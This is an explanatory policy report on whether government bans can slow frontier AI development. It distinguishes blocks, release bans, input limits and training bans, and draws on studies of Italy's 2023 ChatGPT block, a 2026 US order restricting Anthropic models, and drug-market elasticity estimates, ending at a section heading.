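# Can regulatory bans slow frontier AI development?

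## What counts as a ban, and what would it mean to slow frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Few companies build them. Most, including Meta and xAI, are American, but Chinese companies such as Alibaba compete with them. Since 2023 governments have blocked AI services, restricted chip sales and, in June 2026, ordered a developer to cut foreigners off from a model already on sale. Two members of the US Congress have proposed outlawing the most powerful systems. A common objection is that all these measures delay the use of AI in some places without affecting its development. Whether a slowdown would be good is a separate dispute, which matters little if no ban can cause one.

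In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the frontier by danger, reserving the term for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. In practice, the two definitions cover much the same models. Because nobody can predict which models will turn out to be dangerous, Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to start with those that advance the state of the art, and suggested a very large amount of training compute (computing capacity) as a first test.

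### How developers make a frontier model

The main work on a new model starts with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model on thousands of specialised chips, gradually adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. Training on this simple task gives the model surprisingly broad abilities. Pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

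Later training makes the result usable by teaching the model to follow instructions, work through long problems and refuse dangerous requests. Staff can then use the model inside the company before any customer sees it, and this internal use has become important. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company hands a growing share of AI development to its own models and works faster as a result. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports the company's figures that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years ago. Both figures come from Anthropic and measure only code, which is one part of research.

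The last stage is release. A developer can offer the model as a chatbot, sell access through an API (an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model), or publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. A government can reverse the first two kinds of release, but it cannot reverse the third once the weights are public.

Development is the work that leads to a more capable model, including pretraining, later training and internal research use. Deployment means making a finished model available to users. A company can stop one and continue the other, because a training run requires chips, electricity, data and engineers, but no customers.

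Anthropic's actions in late 2026 show that a company can restrict training, release and internal use of its models separately. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises a 30 November essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing three restraints. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models. It also now kept any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. These steps were voluntary, so they are not evidence about bans, but a regulator could in principle order any one of them without the other two. Amodei wants Congress to mandate the third, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

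### Four things a ban can forbid

A *territorial block* forbids the use or sale of an AI service in one country. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT is the standard example. The developer's engineers, chips and most of its customers are usually in other countries.

A *release ban* keeps a model off the market or withdraws it after release. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model that the company had released three days earlier. The order was formally an export control, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for every user (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Later that month the administration took a softer approach with OpenAI, asking it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let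 officials approve access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act, would make approval before release a general licensing rule. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

An *input restriction* limits something that development needs. US voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Export controls on advanced chips restrict an input for developers abroad, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push in Congress to tighten them. Neither measure forbids training runs, and each constrains developers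 only to the extent that they cannot get the input elsewhere or do without it.

A *training ban* forbids development itself. The clearest example, still only a proposal, is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes banning anyone from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. When the bill was unveiled in September 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it long odds in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses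 in November, and Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, saw the bill gaining support, though it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will back it.

Which government acts also matters. A state where no frontier developer is based can block a service or withhold an input it controls, but only a developer's home state can easily send inspectors into the developer's premises.

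### What a delay is

Development delay is how much later the world's best model reaches a given level of capability than it would have without the ban. Write T₀(c) for the date on which some model, anywhere, would have reached level c without the ban, and T₁(c) for the date on which one reaches it with the ban. The delay is then

D(c) = T₁(c) − T₀(c).

The definition concerns the world's best model, so a delay to one company does not delay the frontier by the full amount. Suppose a ban delays the leading developer by six weeks and a rival is four weeks behind. The rival reaches the next level four weeks after the leader would have, so the frontier is delayed by four weeks rather than six.

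Slowing frontier AI development also concerns when a model exists, which may be well before anyone can buy it. Outsiders mostly see released models, so a release ban can look like a slowdown on public charts while development continues as before.

T₀ is hard to measure because nobody observes the world without the ban. Even Anthropic's postponed pretraining doesn't give a precise number, though the company has named both the original month and the new one, because smaller research projects continued in the meantime. Amodei expects those projects to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, UA.News reports.

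A ban can delay AI progress by a fixed amount or slow it permanently. If progress is otherwise steady, a ban that halts it for two months and then ends without after-effects makes every later level of capability arrive two months late. Under a permanent rule that cuts the rate of progress by a fifth, the delay keeps growing. A level that was ten months away arrives two and a half months late, and one that was forty months away arrives ten months late.

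The second idea is close to what people in the 2026 debate call "pacing", which Noahpinion, an economics blog, describes as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a comparison by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, in which a pause is stepping on the brakes and pacing is declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car. If progress would otherwise have accelerated, a rule that holds it at today's speed delays development substantially, even though no slowdown is visible.

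Some rules now under discussion are of this type. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, require developers to stay within limits on the growth of capabilities or inputs. Amodei's waiting period would recur with each new frontier model, so the delays would add up too. Each wait would probably slow development by less than the full 60 to 90 days, since researchers could keep using the previous model.

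Developers can also make up lost time after a ban ends. Critics of a pause argued in 2023 that chips would keep improving while training was paused, so developers would advance rapidly on better hardware once it resumed. If they catch up completely, D(c) falls to zero for later levels, and the ban changes only the path to those levels.

### A model withdrawn for three weeks

A release ban can delay users' access to a model without slowing development. In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes model A on day 0 and immediately starts on model B, which will take 120 days. The government blocks the release of A for 21 days. Users get A three weeks late, but the engineers keep working and finish B on day 120, as they would have without the ban.

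Now let the order take A away from the staff as well, and suppose that with A they work 20 percent faster than with the older model they fall back on. In 21 days without it they get through what would have taken 17.5 days with it, so B arrives 3.5 days late. More generally, a block of b days that hits a share f of the research work, where the model multiplies speed by s, costs roughly

b × f × (1 − 1/s) days.

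The delay is a little over one day if only a third of the work depends on the barred staff, and ten and a half days if the model doubles everyone's speed. These estimates assume that researchers' time is what limits progress, so a developer whose engineers are mostly waiting for chips would lose less time.

The Fable 5 case resembles the version with a partial loss. The directive covered foreign nationals among Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what Tom's Hardware called an 18-day standoff, and users had the model back on 1 July. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so the barred employees lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best tool. Anthropic's two statements don't give the number of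 employees barred. Some researchers also spent part of those weeks training a new safety filter to satisfy the government. On any plausible numbers, all this delayed Anthropic's next model by days, while customers went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

The delay to development could grow. After the directive, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider internal controls that check users' nationality. Under a similar order, a company with such controls could keep serving Americans, but its foreign researchers would still lose access, so the delay to development would grow relative to the delay to deployment. The multiplier s is probably rising too. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) cites a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development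 work, and similar though less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

### The argument that bans delay only deployment

The common reply to bans has four premises:

1. A national block stops people from using a model. It does not stop anyone from training one.
2. The market that the developer loses is too small to change what it invests.
3. If a ban holds one developer back, its rivals go on.
4. If one country holds its developers back, developers in other countries go on.

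Therefore bans delay deployment, not development.

This was reasonable to believe in 2023. The ban in the news was Italy's, which closed one national market to one product while investors were investing heavily in the industry. Models also did little of their developers' research. Even at the start of 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code, so losing access to its newest model would hardly have slowed a developer's research. People who wanted a slowdown had doubts too. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reviews a debate that followed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but none would argue for a simple six-month pause. Most expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and they feared that the most careful developers would obey while others,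 and China, caught up. Those fears are premises 3 and 4.

The argument's weak point is that its first premise is about national blocks, while its conclusion is about bans in general. For a block in a country that hosts no frontier developer, premise 1 is true almost by definition, and only a large loss of revenue could change the result. A release ban by the developer's home state is harder to dismiss, because it can close the whole world market at once and deprive the developer's staff of a research tool. For a training ban, premise 1 is false, so the argument depends on premises 3 and 4 alone. They may not be enough, because a rival that continues training may be behind the leader, and the frontier doesn't advance until the rival catches up. A rule that bound every frontier developer would make premises 3 and 4 false as well.

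One can therefore consistently accept the argument against one ban and reject it against another, as Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI do. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they argue that a US ban on new data centres would not stop superintelligence, because companies would improve their algorithms, use existing data centres or build abroad, and Chinese developers would carry on regardless. They then call for an international prohibition on building superintelligence, with mutual verification. The participants in the 2023 debate had sketched something similar when they asked what a successful pause would require: a ban on models above a set amount of training compute, governments that track high-performance chips at home, and a refusal to export those chips to countries that do not join.

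## What happened when governments blocked AI services?

The first premise of the common argument is that a national block stops people from using a model but doesn't stop anyone from training one. The best evidence on this premise comes from Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023. The block was sudden and lasted four weeks, and neighbouring countries kept access, so economists could compare Italy with them.

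### Italy's block of ChatGPT

According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI paused ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 after finding a fault that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order against the company. He used Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The authority's main complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. A later decision in the same case, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante, 2024), says the authority also complained that ChatGPT produced inaccurate information about people and that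 nothing checked users' ages, although the service was meant for those over 13.

The order required OpenAI to limit its processing of Italians' data. OpenAI complied by refusing connections from Italian IP addresses, which show roughly where a device is. It had reason to act fast because the authority could fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide sales. Bertomeu and colleagues found no advance warning of the decision in press articles.

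On paper, the Garante's power went further than a block on users. Text collected from the web contains personal data about millions of Italians, so an authority that can ban the processing of such data could in principle tell a developer to stop training on it. The Garante didn't try. After a video meeting with OpenAI's managers on 5 April, it set out nine conditions in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

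- publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data to train its algorithms;
- let people in Italy object to the use of data about them that it had obtained from third parties;
- let them correct false information about themselves, or have it erased;
- show the notice to users before they register or return;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
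- let users object to that training;
- ask users their age and turn minors away.

The other two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. Several of the nine conditions concerned training data, but none required OpenAI to stop or postpone a training run.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists among the changes a form that let any European user, not only Italians, keep their chats out of the training data. The block's only direct effect on development was that OpenAI could not train on the chats of Europeans who filled in the form, and this effect was probably tiny.

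The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. PPC Land reports that the court based its ruling almost entirely on a procedural point.

The block had no visible effect on OpenAI's release schedule. The company had released GPT-4 on 14 March, 17 days before it cut Italy off, so it had no finished successor waiting. In mid-April, while the block was in force, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was responding to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and did not mention Italy as the reason. The next major version, GPT-4 Turbo, came out in November. Releases were too infrequent to reveal a delay of a few days, but the conditions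 for lifting the block mainly called for lawyers, web forms and an age check, which a training run does not need.

### Did Italian programmers produce less?

Researchers have mostly studied the block's effects on people who lost the tool, using a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much some outcome changed in Italy when the block began, then subtract the change over the same days in countries without a block:

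effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before).

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as a busy week at the end of a quarter. The result is reliable only if, without the ban, the trend in Italy would have matched the trend in the other countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, had results within three weeks of the order. They followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, with 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Their abstract reports that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days, then recovered.

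The 50 percent drop applies only to releases, which are packaged versions of a program that others can download and install. On an average day, 2.4 percent of the users who listed an employer or other organisation published one. The block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points in Italy. The Italian sample contained about 960 such users, so roughly a dozen fewer people published a release each day. The same users' total activity on GitHub did not fall, and users who listed no organisation showed no clear change on any measure.

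Kreitmeir and Raschky made eight such comparisons for those two days, using four measures for each group of users, and only the one for releases was statistically significant. If the block had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold. The drop may be real, but it is weak evidence that Italian programmers lost half their output, even for two days.

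The same paper has better evidence that people tried to get round the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country, jumped in Italy on Monday 3 April, the first working day without ChatGPT, and fell back over the next three days. Tor is a network that hides where a user is connecting from, and it has unlisted entry points, called bridges, that are hard to block. Use of bridges in Italy was about 9 percent higher that week than data from other EU countries would predict, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had lost time looking for a way round the block and then carried on as before. The timing fits that explanation, but the search data cover all Italians, so they don't show that the programmers who had stopped publishing releases were the ones searching.

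A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced these results with those of a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on each side of the block. For users as a whole, they found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output, with one exception. Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue, meaning to resolve a bug report or request attached to a project, on a given day, though this was rare to begin with.

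The results differed by experience. Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did more work without ChatGPT. They were 8 to 9 percent more likely to be active on a given day, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced users closed fewer issues but otherwise carried on much as before. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in early 2023 misled beginners with confident wrong answers. They cite an analysis of its replies to 517 programming questions, in which 52 percent of the replies were incorrect and readers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They concede that ChatGPT may simply have distracted people.

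Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal who worked on open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). The data covered the eight weeks before the block, four weeks during it and four weeks after. They matched each Italian with French and Portuguese users who had similar profiles and records. During the block, Italians' weekly count of new projects, code changes and proposed changes fell by 6.4 percent relative to the others. Among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2 percent and did not fully recover in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the block, but this result was only marginally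 significant.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time covered after the block began | First two working days, then the next three | First four working days | Four weeks of block, four weeks after |
| Main measure | Did the user publish a release that day? | Did the user do any productive work that day? | How many contributions did the user make that week? |
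| All users | Releases down about 50% for two days, only among users with an organisation | No significant change, except fewer closed issues | Down 6.4% |
| Newer users | No significant change | Up 8 to 9% | Down 15.2% |

Kreitmeir and Raschky's results probably changed between their two papers because the earlier one counts releases, which are so rare that a few people can change the rate a lot, while the later one counts everyday coding by more than four times as many users.

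The conflict with Bonabi and colleagues is harder to resolve. They attribute it to the shorter period in Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper, since software projects take weeks. But that paper's four days fall within the first week of the block, and Bonabi and colleagues' overall estimates stayed about the same when they analyzed only that week. The different measures of productivity may matter more. Someone who contributes every day but gets less done each time looks more productive when the measure is whether they worked at all, and less productive when it is the number of contributions. This doesn't fully explain the conflict either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they used counts. The two teams also defined beginners differently, one as the newest quarter of accounts and the other as roughly the newest half.

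Bonabi and colleagues' estimates also vary from week to week. Output was 7.9 percent lower in the first week of the block, close to normal in the second and third, and 7.4 percent lower in the fourth. The fourth-week estimate is only marginally significant. That week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The model adjusts for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the preceding Monday off to make a long weekend.

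It is also unclear how much access Italians lost. Two rival chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, were apparently unavailable in Italy during the block, although Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper says they were accessible. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's arrival in the EU to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same month for Bard. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, remained available. If many Italians had switched to it, their output should have fallen less in the programming languages it supported. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2 percent in those languages and 8.5 percent in the others, and judged the difference too small to indicate much switching.

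They were less convincing on VPNs. They reasoned that few people would have had one in the first week, so their stable first-week results ruled out a large bias. But the Google data show that Italians were looking for VPNs on the first working day. Evasion would make the measured loss smaller than the true one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), which covers only the 2024 paper, adds that some of the developers may not have used ChatGPT before the block, which would also shrink the measured loss.

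### What investors thought

Bertomeu and colleagues rated listed Italian companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and compared their share prices with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Over the four weeks, the more exposed Italian firms lost around 9 percent of their value relative to the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer firms lost more. Shares in Expert.ai, a Milan-listed company that had just launched a platform built partly on GPT, fell about 8 percent on the day of the announcement.

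These are relative losses. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole, and suggest that the block may have protected some large companies from new competitors. The exposed firms' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which would be odd if investors had priced in only a month without it. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have feared heavier AI regulation by Italy or the EU in future. If so, the 9 percent is a poor measure of what access to ChatGPT was worth to these firms.

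Financial analysts in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version, focuses on this result, and its abstract no longer mentions the fall in company values. Using software that detects AI-written text, the researchers found that Italian analysts used AI less during the block, so the block reduced use despite VPNs. The analysts' forecasts also became less accurate.

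### Why these studies cannot show slower development

None of these studies measures how fast OpenAI or any other company developed new models. Their method, difference-in-differences, could not have detected a slowdown even with perfect data. It detects changes in Italy that did not also happen in the comparison countries, and a delay in frontier development would affect all of them at once. If the block had delayed OpenAI's next model by a month, programmers in Milan and Lyon would both have received it a month late, and comparing the two groups would not have revealed the delay.

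The study periods are also too short, because a developer takes many months to plan, train and test a major model. The longest of the programmer studies ends on 26 May 2023, four weeks after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues followed share prices for only two months after its return.

The closest evidence on AI development comes from a group of users in Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper who write packages, which are shared code that other programmers use. AI developers rely on many of these, especially in Python. Italian package writers became about a third less likely to propose a change to a project on a given day, though the result is only marginally significant and the block lasted just four weeks. An effect on frontier models through this route would be too small to notice.

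The conclusion that Italy's block did not affect AI development is inferred from the circumstances, not measured. OpenAI's engineers and chips were outside Italy, the order's conditions did not cover training runs, and the company kept releasing models. Lost revenue could still have reduced investment, but a four-week block in one country barely tests that.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

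Unlike Italy's block, the US order that withdrew Anthropic's two models in June 2026 came from the developer's own government and applied to some of the developer's staff. The order was an export control. US law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Under a rule of this kind, giving the technology to an engineer in San Francisco with an Indian or French passport counts as exporting it.

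This also helps explain why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. OpenAI could obey the Garante by rejecting connections from one country, since an IP address gives a user's rough location. But a connection doesn't reveal the user's nationality, so a filter based on location would misclassify both an American in Paris and a French citizen in Seattle.

The Italian studies are among the few that measure what happens when programmers suddenly lose an AI model, so they allow a rough estimate of the order's effect on development. Their figures for lost output can replace 1 − 1/s in the earlier formula for a block that reaches the developer's staff. The controls lasted 18 days. If the order had barred all of Anthropic's researchers, which is an extreme assumption, Bonabi and colleagues' overall estimate of 6.4 percent would give a loss of 1.2 days. If it had barred a third of them, the loss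 would be about nine hours, counting 24 hours to a day. Their estimate for novices, 15.2 percent, would give 2.7 days with the whole staff barred. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 results would give a loss close to zero.

These figures could be too low or too high. Many of the Italian developers had probably never used ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than the models Anthropic's engineers now rely on for most of their code. Both suggest a bigger loss in 2026. But Anthropic's foreign employees could still use the company's other models, which would make the loss smaller. Anthropic could measure the loss by comparing the work of its barred and unbarred engineers before and after 12 June, much as the economists compared Italians with their neighbours.

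Anthropic staff also spent some time training a new safety filter before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Like Italy, the government asked for changes to a finished product and did not make the product's return depend on slowing work on the next one. Unlike the privacy notice Italy asked for, which needed lawyers, the filter needed people who can train models, and they might otherwise have been working on a successor.

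The order did not stop Anthropic's rivals either. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready the same month, though the government asked it to stagger the release. Within weeks, the government had restricted access to the newest models of two leading developers, but it told neither to stop training.

A longer order could slow development more. If a company's models did much of its research, an order that kept foreign researchers from using each new model for six months could set back development by weeks, as well as delaying deployment, even if it restricted only access.

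### DeepSeek, late launches and the EU's new power

Other blocks look more like Italy's. In January 2025 the Garante ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become popular, to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended from February until late April. Australia and Taiwan, among others, barred it from government devices. DeepSeek released an improved version of its main model in March, while both the Italian and the South Korean restrictions were in force, and an improved version of its reasoning model in May. It also published the models' weights, so an Italian company with suitable hardware could run them without DeepSeek's app. The restrictions were meant to control where Italians' and Koreans' data went, and they did, but they gave regulators little power over a developer whose staff and chips were in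 China.

Some developers have kept their products out of the EU without a government order. The effect on the developer is similar to that of a ban, because it has no customers there for a time. These absences also lasted much longer than Italy's four-week block. Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its first release in the United States and Britain, and by then Google had moved it to a stronger model, PaLM 2. The Claude chatbot took about 14 months to arrive, during which Anthropic released two new generations of it, Claude 2 and Claude 3. In 2024 Meta released new models that could interpret images but withheld them from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

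These cases show that a developer can work without European users for a year or more, but not whether their absence slows it down, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed if it had launched in Europe in 2023. The companies also chose these delays themselves, presumably when they could tolerate the lost sales. A forced exclusion could come at a worse time or last indefinitely.

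Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose models. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer ordered to withdraw a model would lose access for that model to all 27 member states, a market of about 450 million people, more than seven times Italy's population.

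However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Developers of the largest models must still notify the Commission once their training compute passes a set threshold. A withdrawal order would therefore work like the Garante's block on a larger scale. The developer could keep training in the United States or China, and would have to decide whether European sales were worth the changes the Commission wanted.

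## How much does the loss of a market reduce investment in AI development?

A developer shut out of the EU would have fewer customers to pay for training its models. The common argument's second premise is that this loss is too small to change how much the developer invests.

Defenders of this premise could point to large investments in 2023. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put private investment that year at $67.2 billion in American AI companies and $7.8 billion in Chinese ones. These figures cover AI companies of every kind and leave out what Google or Meta spend on their own research, so they are only a rough guide to investment in frontier development. Big technology companies' investments in frontier developers are more relevant. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI over several years. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion that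 September, and Google promised it up to $2 billion in October, half a year after Italy blocked ChatGPT.

Anthropic's revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. Amazon and Google had promised to invest almost 150 times that amount in the company. They were investing for sales they expected years later, and a month without Italian customers made almost no difference to those sales.

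### How the sums grew

The AI Index team's count of investment in American AI companies rose to $109.1 billion in 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI closed a $40 billion funding round and investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in 2026. That is nearly as much as all American AI companies together attracted in 2023. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, raised $81 billion in November and was the largest on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

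Anthropic's revenue grew even faster, from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its operations now bring in more cash than they use. In 2023, losing a market could affect Anthropic's budget only by changing investors' expectations, but by 2026 it would also have reduced the company's existing revenue.

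### What drug research shows

Economists call the link between sales and research the market-size effect. A company pays for research once and can then sell the result to any number of customers. Suppose a project costs $100 million and the company expects to earn $101 million from it. If a government closes a market that accounts for 2 percent of those earnings, the company expects only about $99 million and drops the project. A project with the same cost and expected earnings of $300 million would still go ahead. So the size of the effect depends on how many projects are close to breaking even. Economists measure the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in innovation when the market grows or shrinks by 1 percent.

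The best evidence comes from medicines, because the number of people who need a drug often changes for reasons unrelated to science. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American population. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew relative to the market for those that young people take. They found that a 1 percent increase in the potential market for a category of drugs led to roughly 4 percent more new non-generic drugs in that category.

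Pierre Dubois, Olivier de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) got a much smaller number in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. They used sales data from several countries to estimate how the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) changes with expected revenue. Their preferred elasticity was 0.23. On average, one more new drug required another $2.5 billion in market revenue.

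The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Acemoglu and Linn inferred the size of a market from the age and income of the population. If spending per patient was rising in the same categories for other reasons, the market grew more than they measured, and their elasticity is too high. An elasticity of 4 is also hard to believe over a long period. If a market grows by 1 percent and the number of drugs sharing it grows by 4 percent, revenue per drug falls by about 3 percent, which should discourage further entry. Dubois and colleagues' estimate fits better with what a new drug costs to develop.

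Both teams counted drugs rather than measuring research spending. If each extra dollar of research yields fewer drugs than the last, a 1 percent rise in the number of drugs requires more than a 1 percent rise in spending. An elasticity of 0.25, close to Dubois and colleagues' figure, may therefore be too low for spending. An elasticity of 1 describes a developer that always spends the same fraction of its expected profits on development.

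### Working out the loss

For a small market, the calculation is simple:

proportional fall in development spending ≈ elasticity × share of expected profits lost.

Italy accounts for about 2 percent of the world economy. If a government closed a market that would have supplied that share of a developer's expected profits, development spending would fall by 0.5 percent at an elasticity of 0.25 and by 2 percent at an elasticity of 1. Even at Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity of 4, it would fall by only 8 percent.

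Anthropic's sales give a starting point for the larger markets. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of them in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic has not published a figure for the EU, but if the remaining third or slightly more were divided among all other countries except China in proportion to the size of their economies, the EU would account for roughly a tenth of total sales. The true share could be higher. CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich* (2025) reported that Europe, the Middle East and Africa were together Anthropic's fastest-growing region, with annualised revenue up more than ninefold in a year.

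Counting users would greatly overstate the revenue Anthropic would lose from a ban in a country with many casual users. Nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But subscriptions brought in only $789 million that year, about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue. Most of the rest came from customers who pay by usage.

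The simple formula becomes inaccurate when the share is large, since an elasticity of 4 and a share of 65 percent would give a fall of 260 percent. If the elasticity stays constant, the exact version is

fall in spending = 1 − (1 − share lost)^elasticity.

The table applies it to a permanent ban. The last column converts the fall in spending into a delay, assuming that spending would otherwise double every year. For example, a developer whose spending falls by 10 percent reaches any given budget about eight weeks later than planned.

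| Market lost | Assumed share of expected profits | Fall in spending, elasticity 0.25 | Fall in spending, elasticity 1 | Delay in reaching the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A market of Italy's size | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 3 to 11 days |
| EU, estimated from its economy | 10% | 3% | 10% | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Everything outside the United States | 35% | 10% | 35% | 2 to 7.5 months |
| United States | 65% | 23% | 65% | 4.5 to 18 months |

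These estimates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they treat one company's revenue in one year as a guide to future profits and borrow elasticities from a different industry. The delays are also in spending, which is only one ingredient of progress. But the rows differ so much that the main result probably holds despite these errors. The premise holds for Italy but not for the United States. The EU is somewhere between them, and permanent exclusion from it could delay a developer's spending by weeks.

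### Temporary blocks

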